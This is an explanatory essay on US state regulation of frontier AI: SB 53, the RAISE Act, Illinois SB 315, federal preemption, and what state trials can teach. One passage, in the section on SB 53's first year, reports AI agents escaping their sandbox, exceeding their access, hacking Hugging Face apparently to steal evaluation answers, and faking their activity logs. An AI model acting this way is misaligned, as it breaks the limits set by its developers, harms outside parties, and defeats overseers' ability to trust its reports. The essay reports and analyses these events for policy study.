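# State experimentation and the regulation of frontier AI in the United States

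## The question, the state laws and the meaning of preemption

State experimentation is the idea that each U.S. state can try its own policies, and that other states can then copy what works and avoid what fails. Its defenders usually trace it to Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in the Supreme Court case *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Since 2025 the idea has been part of a dispute about artificial intelligence. California, New York and Illinois have enacted safety laws for the companies that build the most powerful AI models, while the White House and some members of Congress want federal law to override such state rules.

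### The ice case

In 1925 Oklahoma declared making and selling ice a public business, like supplying water or gas, and required anyone in it to have a licence from the state's Corporation Commission. The commission could refuse a licence where existing plants already met local demand. The New State Ice Company had a licence and had invested $500,000 in its Oklahoma City business. When a man named Liebmann began building an ice plant there without applying for a licence, the company sued to stop him.

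The company lost at every level, including the Supreme Court, where the vote was six to two. Justice George Sutherland, writing for the majority, treated the ice business as an ordinary trade like baking or shoemaking. In his view, a state violated the Fourteenth Amendment when it shut newcomers out of such a trade, and calling the law an experiment did not make it constitutional.

Many people blamed the Depression on unbridled competition, and some businessmen wanted licences like Oklahoma's in every industry with too many factories. Brandeis, joined by Justice Harlan Stone, wrote that nobody knew whether they were right, and that the obstacles to success seemed insuperable. He did not argue that Oklahoma's law was good policy, but he objected that nobody would ever find out if judges struck down each attempt. A state whose citizens were willing could act as a laboratory, he wrote, and test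 new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

People who quote the sentence often forget its last words, "without risk to the rest of the country." Brandeis offered them as a fact about federalism, not as a test that a law must pass, but his argument depends on them because a failed trial does little harm to the nation only if its effects stay within the state. Oklahoma's law came close to meeting that condition. According to testimony in the case, retail and commercial customers took more than four fifths of the ice sold in Oklahoma City in April 1930, and less than 3% went to cool railway cars. If licensing raised the price, mostly Oklahomans paid the increase. Other states could watch the results. Arkansas passed a similar law in 1929, and legislators introduced bills in five more states.

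People remember the case mainly for its dissent. The Court never overruled the majority's ruling, but later decisions that accept broad legislative power to regulate have in effect superseded it, as the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann* explains.

### Frontier models and the companies that build them

The three state laws define a frontier model in the same way, as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion steps of arithmetic). A foundation model is an AI model that learns from a broad set of data, produces general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The total includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training in which the model learns from scored attempts), so a developer can cross the threshold by training an older model further.

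*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that only a handful of firms have the computing resources, expertise and money to train models at this scale. It reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above the threshold (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen within a factor of ten below it. The count is best treated as a minimum, because it relies on outside estimates and companies rarely publish their training totals. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the firms that the Illinois law covers.

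These companies sell the same model in every state, mostly because of cost. The main expense is training and testing the model, which then runs on the company's own servers and answers users in Chicago and Dallas in the same way. A separate version for Illinois would require more training, or at least another round of testing, for a fraction of the sales. Much of what the state laws regulate also cannot vary by state. A safety document on a company's website, for example, is available to readers everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, concludes that the three states have created a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers will operate their models in those states and nationwide.

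### What the three laws require

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, whose text is in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California SB 53* (2025). New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which took its final form in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Illinois's is SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The laws share long passages word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how New York rewrote its act to align it with California's. Illinois then built on both.

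All three laws concern catastrophic risk, which they define narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of these ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them; or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The definition does not cover bias in hiring software or a chatbot's bad advice to a teenager, and states that regulate these problems do so in other laws.

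A frontier developer is any company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. Most of the duties fall on *large* frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must describe ten matters listed in the statutes, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and the risks from models that the company uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

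Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report must include the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The statutes list four kinds:

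- theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

Only the last does not require harm to have happened. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in the other two states, but only 24 hours in all three if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers also send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

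These laws don't specify how safe a model has to be. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. No state approves a model before release, although New York and Illinois require large developers to register. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework or for making a materially false statement about following it. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, though the company still chooses what to promise and can change it if it publishes the change.

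Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. They apply only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers do not face them for neglecting their own duties under the same chapter.

| State | Takes effect | Agency that receives incident reports | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
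| Illinois | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest company a state can fine. The leading developers earn many times that, so the fine alone is unlikely to change their behavior. Fines for several violations could add up, and a public lawsuit over a broken safety promise would also hurt a company, but it is not yet clear how attorneys general will use this power.

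The audits in the Illinois row are the largest departure from the common core. Illinois's governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, making the state the first to require developers to hire an independent auditor each year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). No audit will take place there before 2028. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). As of early December 2026, SB 53 is the only one of the three laws in force.

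### Preemption and its forms

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law. The resulting displacement of state law is called federal preemption, and Congress can choose how far it extends.

Ceiling preemption sets a federal rule that states may not exceed. For example, a state cannot require its own, stricter version of the federal nutrition panel on food labels. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum and leaves stricter state rules alone, as with the minimum wage, which many states set above the federal figure. If Congress adopted California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents as a ceiling, the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois would no longer apply, but they would stand if Congress adopted it as a floor.

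A moratorium temporarily bans state regulation, with or without a federal rule in its place. The best-known example, a ten-year ban on most state rules restricting AI models or systems, came without a federal rule. It was part of a 2025 budget bill in Congress until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts it with the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft of June 2026 that would bar state laws on AI model development for three years and impose federal duties instead. The draft would act as both a moratorium and a ceiling, because the federal duties would be the only ones specific to model development until the bar expired.

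Two of the three states themselves preempt local rules. SB 53 voids city and county rules on the same subject adopted since the start of 2025, and the Illinois act gives the state exclusive power to regulate frontier models. The legislators evidently saw a drawback in letting every locality run its own experiment. SB 53 also expressly yields to federal preemption, and all three statutes let a developer meet its reporting duty by following a federal rule if the state has found that rule substantially equivalent or stricter.

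### The case for state trials and the case against

Supporters of the state laws argue first that the federal government has not legislated. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act, the Springfield Business Journal reported, he said that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had "so far been unwilling". No federal statute requires a developer to publish a safety framework or report an incident, but CSIS describes other federal measures: agreements under which federal evaluators test the models of five leading companies before release, a voluntary framework for such testing that the White House issued in June 2026, and an export control directive that same month that cut off non-US citizens from two of Anthropic's models.

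Supporters also claim that Congress can learn from state trials. CSIS argues this by comparing six state bills. California's earlier SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, was vetoed in 2024, while lighter laws that resemble what companies already do were enacted. Congress has clearly drawn on the state laws, since the Future of Privacy Forum finds the same frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports in the 2026 federal draft. But there were hardly any results to learn from. When the draft appeared, California's SB 53 had been in force for five months, and the state's first public summary of incidents was not due until January 2027. By then the states had tested which bills can become law, which is useful to know, but not which rules prevent harm.

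Opponents object that a few states are making national policy without a national vote. The laws' own sponsors promote their national effect. Dougherty (2026), reporting on the Illinois signing, described a "state-driven national standard" and gave lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market. Customers in Ohio and Texas also bear a company's compliance costs and any delay to its products, though they did not elect the legislators responsible. The Trump administration also objects that state laws are inconsistent. Its executive order of December 2025, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarises, directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in the name of one "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant" state ones.

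These two objections are in tension. If the state laws are discordant, no single state has set the national rule. If three legislatures have in effect set it, their laws largely agree, and discord does little harm. Lawyers reading the same statutes disagree about how much they differ. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine describes "substantially harmonized" legislation. An opponent can consistently raise both objections only by treating one as a description of today and the other as a forecast.

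The opponents do have a good point about Brandeis's eight words. Frontier AI is about as unlike Oklahoma ice as a product can be. A strict rule in California affects people everywhere, and a weak one would too, since a model that helped someone make a biological weapon would not confine the deaths to the state whose rule had failed. (The benefits also travel: anyone in Ohio can read a framework that California made a company publish.)

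But the dissent does not argue for federal preemption either. Brandeis was writing against judges who struck down a state law under the Fourteenth Amendment, and no federal statute was at issue. He claimed the power to experiment for both "the States and the Nation", so Congress would be using that power if it replaced the three state laws with a federal trial. If it banned state rules without replacing them, it would be stopping the experiment, which Brandeis called "a grave responsibility".

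## What a state can learn from a frontier AI rule

If Congress halted state experiments with frontier AI rules, the country would lose whatever the states were about to learn from them. The size of that loss depends on the kind of knowledge. Within a year or two, a state can find out whether a rule is workable, meaning whether companies can comply and whether the rule catches the events its drafters had in mind. Finding out whether the rule makes a catastrophe less likely is much harder, and for frontier AI perhaps no state can do it soon enough to be useful.

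### What a policy trial needs

In a drug trial, researchers compare patients who receive a treatment with similar patients who don't. States create a rough version of this by accident when one adopts a law and its neighbor does not. Oklahoma's ice law would have been a good test, because an economist could have compared the price of ice in Oklahoma City with the price in a similar city across the state line. Legislators in states considering the same law would have wanted the results.

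A state rule can serve as a trial only when several conditions hold at once. States must do different things, or there is nothing to compare. Some people or companies must fall outside the rule but resemble those under it. Officials must be able to count the outcome, and it must happen often enough for a change to stand out from chance. Some politician must have a reason to go first, and someone able to act on the results must read them.

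### Who has a reason to go first

Economists have long doubted that states have much reason to go first with a new policy. Susan Rose-Ackerman set out the problem in *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980). A governor who tries something new bears the expense of designing it and takes the blame if it fails, while other states can copy it cheaply if it succeeds. A politician who mainly wants to be reelected will often prefer to wait for another state's results. Economists call this free-riding, and if every state does it, no state experiments.

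Koleman Strumpf built a formal model of local policy experimentation in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (2002). Local governments in the model do not know how well a new policy will work, and they learn from each other's trials as well as their own. No locality counts the benefit that its trial brings to the others, so localities can experiment too little. A central government would count that benefit and might experiment more, though Strumpf did not conclude that it always would. Whether it would depends largely on how alike the localities are, because a place gains little by waiting for a neighbor's results if those results would not apply there.

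*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015), by Steven Callander and Bård Harstad, models states that choose both whether to experiment and which policy to try. Suppose one state prefers strict rules and another prefers mild ones. They would learn most by testing fairly similar policies, since each could then use the other's results. But if a state tests a policy its neighbor likes, the neighbor can copy it instead of running its own experiment. Each state therefore moves away from what the other wants, and the experiments end up too different to be of much use to other states. A single national rule imposed at the start leaves no differences to learn from. Callander and Harstad found that letting states experiment before the central government imposes one policy on all of them can work better than either approach. States then compete to have their own policy chosen, which rewards experimenting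 and makes the experiments more similar.

Brian Galle and Joseph Leahy, in *Laboratories of Democracy?* (2009), questioned how far the free-riding argument holds in practice. Copying another state's policy takes work, for example, because officials have to hear of it, judge whether it succeeded and adapt it to their own state. The more work this takes, the less they gain by waiting for another state to act first.

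States innovate all the time. *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy* (Tyler and Gerken, 2021) argues that this is because the real laboratories are national networks of interest groups, activists and funders, which draft the bills, supply the research and reward the politicians who take up the bills. One of its examples is the law on public-sector unions that Iowa's Republicans passed after the 2016 elections. It drew heavily on a proposal by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes model bills for state legislators.

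Frontier AI fits that account better than it fits the models of self-interested states. Free-riding should be especially tempting here, because other states get much of the benefit of California's law without copying it. Yet three governors signed such laws within ten months. Outside groups and companies helped supply the content. CSIS notes that Anthropic published its own proposed framework explicitly as a recommendation to legislators. The three laws also share long passages, although Callander and Harstad's model would predict that the states diverge.

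This solves the problem of who goes first, but it does little to help measure the law's effects, because a group that wants its law in every state has no reason to leave a few states out as a comparison.

### A state law whose effect researchers could measure

Researchers have measured an effect of state data-breach laws. California's, the first, took effect in 2003 and requires companies to tell residents when someone has stolen their personal data. Most other states followed at different times over the rest of the decade. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used those different dates to measure the laws' effect on identity theft.

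The study used consumers' reports of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to estimate how the number of reports in each state changed when its law took effect. The statistical model accounted for lasting differences between states, such as a consistently high level of fraud, and for changes that affected the whole country in the same year, such as a new kind of scam. As a hypothetical example, if reports rose by 5% in a state that had just passed a law and by 11% in similar states without one, the six-point gap would count as evidence that the law worked.

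"Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?" found that state disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by a modest 6.1% on average. The data are imperfect because many victims never report to the Federal Trade Commission. A breach notice might also prompt more of them to report, which would hide some of the benefit. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. So even with about fifty jurisdictions, staggered adoption dates and a very common crime, the researchers needed most of a decade of records to detect the change.

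The design worked because the laws treated people differently depending on where they lived. When criminals obtained records from the data broker ChoicePoint, the company at first notified only about 35,000 Californians, in early 2005, because no other state's law required notice. After a public outcry, it also wrote to about 110,000 people elsewhere. Companies that notify everyone make it harder to compare states, but for several years enough companies did only what each state's law required for a difference to remain.

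### Why that design fails for frontier models

Developers run the same models under the same safety framework in every state, so California's frontier AI law gives Texans whatever protection it gives Californians. The absence of a catastrophe in Texas would therefore not be evidence about the effect of having no law.

Researchers could try to compare companies instead of states, but there are too few of them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers roughly five to eight companies. The companies outside it are smaller or have trained less powerful models, so they were already less likely to cause a catastrophe. In some fields, economists compare firms just above a legal threshold with firms just below it, on the theory that the two groups are nearly alike, but here each group might contain one company or none.

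Differences between the state laws make it only slightly easier to learn what a rule does. Only Illinois requires audits, but the same large developers fall under all three laws, so the audits will reach all of them at about the same time and leave no similar unaudited companies for comparison.

The remaining option is to compare the companies before and after a law takes effect, but too much else is changing. For example, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports a 2026 finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. SB 53 could have contributed, since a company that faces a fine for breaking its published promises has a reason to promise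 less. Competition between the companies or a change of view about the risks could equally explain it. Counting the companies that weakened their promises can't separate these causes, because there is no developer outside the law to compare them with.

### Five quiet years

Even a perfect comparison group would not solve the other difficulty, that catastrophes are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without any rule AI catastrophes would happen at an average rate of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years, and that a rule halves that rate. If catastrophes occur independently and at a steady rate *r*, the probability of seeing none in *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*). For five years, this is *e*^(−0.25), or 0.78, without the rule and *e*^(−0.125), or 0.88, with it, so five years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the rule works.

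Five years without a catastrophe is likely whether or not the rule works. A legislator who starts out 50% confident that the rule halves the risk should be about 53% confident after those five years.

| Years without a catastrophe | Probability without the rule | Probability with the rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 120 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 20 |

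Statisticians often look for evidence at least as strong as the last row before they call a question settled, which on these numbers would take 120 years without a catastrophe. A catastrophe would not settle the question either. The chance of at least one catastrophe within five years is 22% without the rule and 12% with it, so one would count against the rule by less than two to one. The real uncertainty is larger, because nobody knows the starting rate and it probably changes with each generation of models.

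If lesser incidents are common, a single year of reports could be enough to show that something had changed. Suppose developers would report 40 a year without the rule and the rule cuts that to 20. If the underlying rate had stayed at 40, the chance of a year with 20 or fewer would be about 1 in 2,700. Even if officials had only one earlier year for comparison, a drop from 40 to 20 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

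A regulator would have to interpret a drop in reported incidents carefully. With no untreated group for comparison, the regulator could not rule out that the companies had improved for their own reasons. Companies can report only the incidents they notice, so weaker monitoring could also lower the count. Conversely, a rule that made companies watch their models more closely would raise the count at first. Fewer incidents would mean fewer catastrophes only if the two have similar causes, which is plausible for an escaped model but much less so for a terrorist who gets useful advice from a chatbot unnoticed.

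For the state laws, the most important limit is that a state can count only the incidents its definition covers. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 count only once harm has happened. A count of those incidents could stay at or near zero for years, which would make it no more useful than a count of catastrophes.

### SB 53's first year

California meant its law to produce information. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that make companies publish more, protect whistleblowers and report harmful events, so that later rules can be based on better knowledge. The legislature adopted much of this in SB 53, whose findings repeat the report's phrase "robust and transparent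 evidence environment" (text in AGORA).

Supporters of this approach come from different political camps. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma that acting early can entrench bad policy while waiting can leave people exposed, because the law gathers evidence first. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, praises the law for building rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms".

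The published frameworks let outsiders check whether developers keep their safety commitments. In February 2026, less than six weeks after the law took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI says that it complied with the law. In September the group made a similar complaint about OpenAI's Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so.

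The Midas Project cannot take either complaint further because only the attorney general can sue. Without a ruling from a court or official, an allegation leaves other states unsure what the duty to follow a framework requires.

Incident reporting had its first serious test in July. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them. According to KQED, the models were supposed to work in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to the internet except an internal service that fetched software, but they found an unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's network and reached the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to steal the answers to the evaluation. About 700 AI agents joined the attack, according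 to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The research nonprofit METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

California's Office of Emergency Services concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report any of this. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told lawmakers at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Because the attack killed and injured nobody, the only kind of reportable incident that might have applied was deception of the developer, and SB 53 excludes deception that happens in a test designed to provoke it. A lawyer could still argue that OpenAI had a duty to report, since it had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. A spokesperson for the office said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

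The hearing still produced a useful finding about the law. One event can reveal a gap in a definition without a comparison group or statistics, because anyone can check whether the text covers it. California learned in one summer that its reporting rule does not cover a case in which a company lost control of its most advanced models and they attacked another business. The rule also did not cover the further incidents that came to light at Anthropic and Meta.

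The gap lies partly in the expert report that guided the law. Its section on reporting harmful events focuses on what happens after a company deploys a model. The models that attacked Hugging Face were in testing and included one that OpenAI had not yet released.

This lesson did not come through SB 53, however. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and disclosed it. OpenAI then published its own account and let outside researchers look into the attack. According to Mission Local, the researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI had responded. OpenAI says it realized that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, and a duty to report within 15 days of discovery cannot help before the company discovers the incident.

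Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He may be right about what the text covered, but the bill was vetoed, so nobody can know whether its audits would have led OpenAI to build a better sandbox.

### Who reads the results

Other states also need information about how SB 53 is working, but the law gives most of it to a few officials. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The exemption is sensible for reports that might describe an unfixed security flaw, but it means that officials in New York or Illinois have to rely on what California chooses to release.

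Even California's legislators do not seem well informed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The office has at least gained some expertise, since Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works there.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has tried to learn more by other means. He opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in mid-November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI obstructed the investigation and answered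 the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The state also says that OpenAI has withheld the full set of incidents it knows about. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

California's suit against OpenAI rests mainly on older law. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes but not SB 53. If the case proceeds, OpenAI will probably have to hand over documents and let staff testify under oath, which could teach officials more about the company's safety practices than a year of SB 53 filings has. But officials would be learning about only one company, after one accident, and through the state's general power to sue.

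In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 November, the governor's office published recommendations from a state report on which four outside experts advised. The recommendations include wider incident reporting, baseline safety standards set by the state instead of the companies, independent testing throughout a model's development, and power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

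The summer's events directly support wider reporting. The governor's office counts dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If developers had to report these, California would have enough reports to compare from year to year, like the 40 in the invented example. The trial gives less support to the other proposals. The attack showed that OpenAI's own precautions failed, but no state has yet set safety standards for these companies, so the year produced no evidence on whether such standards would work better.

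California's first official results will come from two yearly summaries, both anonymized and aggregated. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish one on the incident reports it receives (McGuireWoods 2025), and the attorney general must publish one on reports from employees (ZwillGen). Because the law covers so few companies, officials may have to remove a good deal of detail to keep readers from guessing which company an incident involved.

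The incident summary may well contain very few reports or none. There would then be at least three possible explanations: the companies had no serious incidents, the definition excluded the ones they had, or someone failed to report. The Hugging Face attack already supports the second explanation, and only an official with access to the companies' records could rule out the third.

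## How frontier AI rules spread from state to state

New York and Illinois acted before seeing the results of California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and Illinois legislators passed SB 315 less than five months after it did. Both measures still share long passages with California's law. Political scientists call the spread of a policy from one government to others *policy diffusion*. Much of their research concerns when officials copy a policy because it worked and when they copy it for some other reason.

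### Four ways for a policy to spread

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) distinguishes four ways that policies spread between governments. Officials may learn from how a policy turned out elsewhere and adopt it if it seems to have succeeded. They may imitate a government they want to resemble, without much regard to how its policy turned out. They may respond to economic competition, for example by refusing to ban smoking in bars when customers could drive to the next town. Or a higher level of government may coerce them by withholding money or overriding their rules.

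Learning and imitation can look the same from outside. In Shipan and Volden's example, a child who sees someone touch a hot burner and then avoids it has learned, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating.

Shipan and Volden tested the four mechanisms on the antismoking rules that the 675 largest U.S. cities adopted between 1975 and 2000, and found evidence of all four. Larger cities were better at learning and relied less on imitation, and the effect of imitation faded sooner than the effects of the other mechanisms. The coercion came from state governments, many of which passed laws that overrode local smoking rules. The tobacco industry sought such laws to stop cities from adopting stricter rules.

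Researchers studying the spread of city smoking rules had no direct measure of whether each city's rule worked, so their proxy for learning was how widely other cities in the state had already adopted the rule. They justified this by noting that later research showed smoking rules to be effective and that cities rarely repealed them. Without such evidence, they warned, it would be harder to tell what cities were learning from each other. Applied to frontier AI, the same proxy would count Illinois as having learned from two earlier laws, although one had been in force for a few months and the other had not yet taken effect.

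### Do states copy what works?

The best-known evidence that policies spread from state to state comes from children's health insurance. In 1997 Congress created a program that gives states money to insure children whose families earn too much for Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. States had a good deal of freedom to design their own versions. Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, studied the changes they made from 1998 to 2001 by comparing states in pairs. For each pair and year, Volden checked whether the first state changed its program to look more like the second's. Fifty states make 2,450 pairs a year, since Ohio copying Utah and Utah copying Ohio count separately.

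States were more likely to copy successful programs than failing ones. Evidence of success mattered most for changes that lowered costs, and it mattered more to legislatures than to administrative agencies. States also tended to copy others with similar politics, populations and budgets, not just their neighbors.

Boehmke (2009), in *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?*, showed that the usual form of this method can severely overstate copying. If ten states adopt the same rule one after another, each for its own reasons, the tenth will look as if it copied the other nine. Volden's main finding comes from comparing successful programs with failing ones, so it may be more reliable than a raw count of copying, but it could have a related problem. If a program succeeded because of its sensible design, and other states independently chose the same design, they would seem to be copying the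 successful program.

Even taken at face value, the result depends on conditions that don't hold for frontier AI. States ran different insurance programs at the same time, and officials could count insured children within a year or two.

DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, studied a much wider sample of 602 state policies adopted between the 1950s and 2020, on subjects from education and taxes to guns and abortion. For each state that had not yet adopted a policy, they looked at the states most like it, such as the 15 nearest or the 15 with the closest presidential vote. They scored, from −1 to +1, whether more of those states had adopted the policy than chance would predict. If 16 states have a policy and 10 of them are among a state's 15 nearest, its score for geography is almost 1.

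A statistical model then estimated how much each score raised the odds of adoption in a given year. Geography mattered about as much in the 2010s (a coefficient of 0.42) as in the 1970s (0.36). Similarity in presidential voting mattered little in the 1970s (0.10) but much more by the 2010s (0.48). The strongest predictor in the 2010s was whether states under the same party's full control had already adopted the policy (0.64). If a state has a 5% chance of adopting a policy in a given year, raising its geography score from 0 to 1 increases that chance to about 7%, and raising its party score by the same amount increases it to about 9%.

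DellaVigna and Kim also simulated the spread of a hypothetical policy that California introduced in 2000. It spread mainly through the West under the adoption patterns of the 1990s. Under those of the 2010s, it spread to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, and nearby Utah and Arizona became less likely to adopt it.

Republican-leaning states were the slowest to expand Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, even though the federal government paid nearly the whole cost and these states had a larger share of residents who would have gained coverage. When the original Medicaid program began in 1966, a state's politics did not predict when it would join.

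For most of the 602 policies, DellaVigna and Kim had no measure of whether the policy worked. Among the smaller group that economists had evaluated, party had become more important in the spread of both effective and ineffective policies. They also caution that their estimates describe patterns and don't identify causes. Two states might pass the same law because one copied the other, or because the same lobbyist visited both.

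### From SB 1047 to SB 315

California's SB 1047, the first in the chain of frontier AI bills, was much more demanding than any that passed. It would have put duties on developers, the operators of the computing clusters where they train models, and outside auditors. Cluster operators would have had to identify their customers, and developers would have had to be able to shut down a model completely, along with modified copies of it (a "kill switch"). The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million of computing to train. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time.

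In his September 2024 veto of SB 1047, Governor Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give the public false confidence while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only models above 10^26 operations and puts most of its duties on the richest companies. An early draft would have partly met his objection by having the attorney general report to the legislature on dangerous smaller developers, but legislators removed that provision. He more likely signed SB 53 because it requires much less of companies than SB 1047 would have.

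Senator Wiener's new bill, SB 53, dropped the kill switch and the duties on computing clusters but kept safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections. The expert report that Newsom commissioned, published in June 2025, favored evaluation by independent third parties. In July legislators added a duty to hire an outside auditor to SB 53, but they removed it before the final vote, leaving only a duty to disclose any outside evaluation.

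SB 53 weakened some provisions but strengthened others. Earlier drafts set the threshold for a catastrophic event at 100 deaths, and the final text lowered it to 50. SB 53 was also the first of these bills to include the risk that a developer loses control of its model. New York, Illinois and the Massachusetts bill adopted both changes.

New York initially moved ahead of California. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, and the early version was stricter in several ways. It required outside audits and protected whistleblowers. It also covered cheaper models made by *distillation*, in which developers train a small model to reproduce the abilities of a larger one. CSIS traces that provision to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that performed surprisingly well and reportedly cost only about $6 million.

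New York's final text dropped all three provisions and follows SB 53 in most respects. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the loss of the audits to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports and added an office to oversee developers and a requirement that large developers file information about their ownership.

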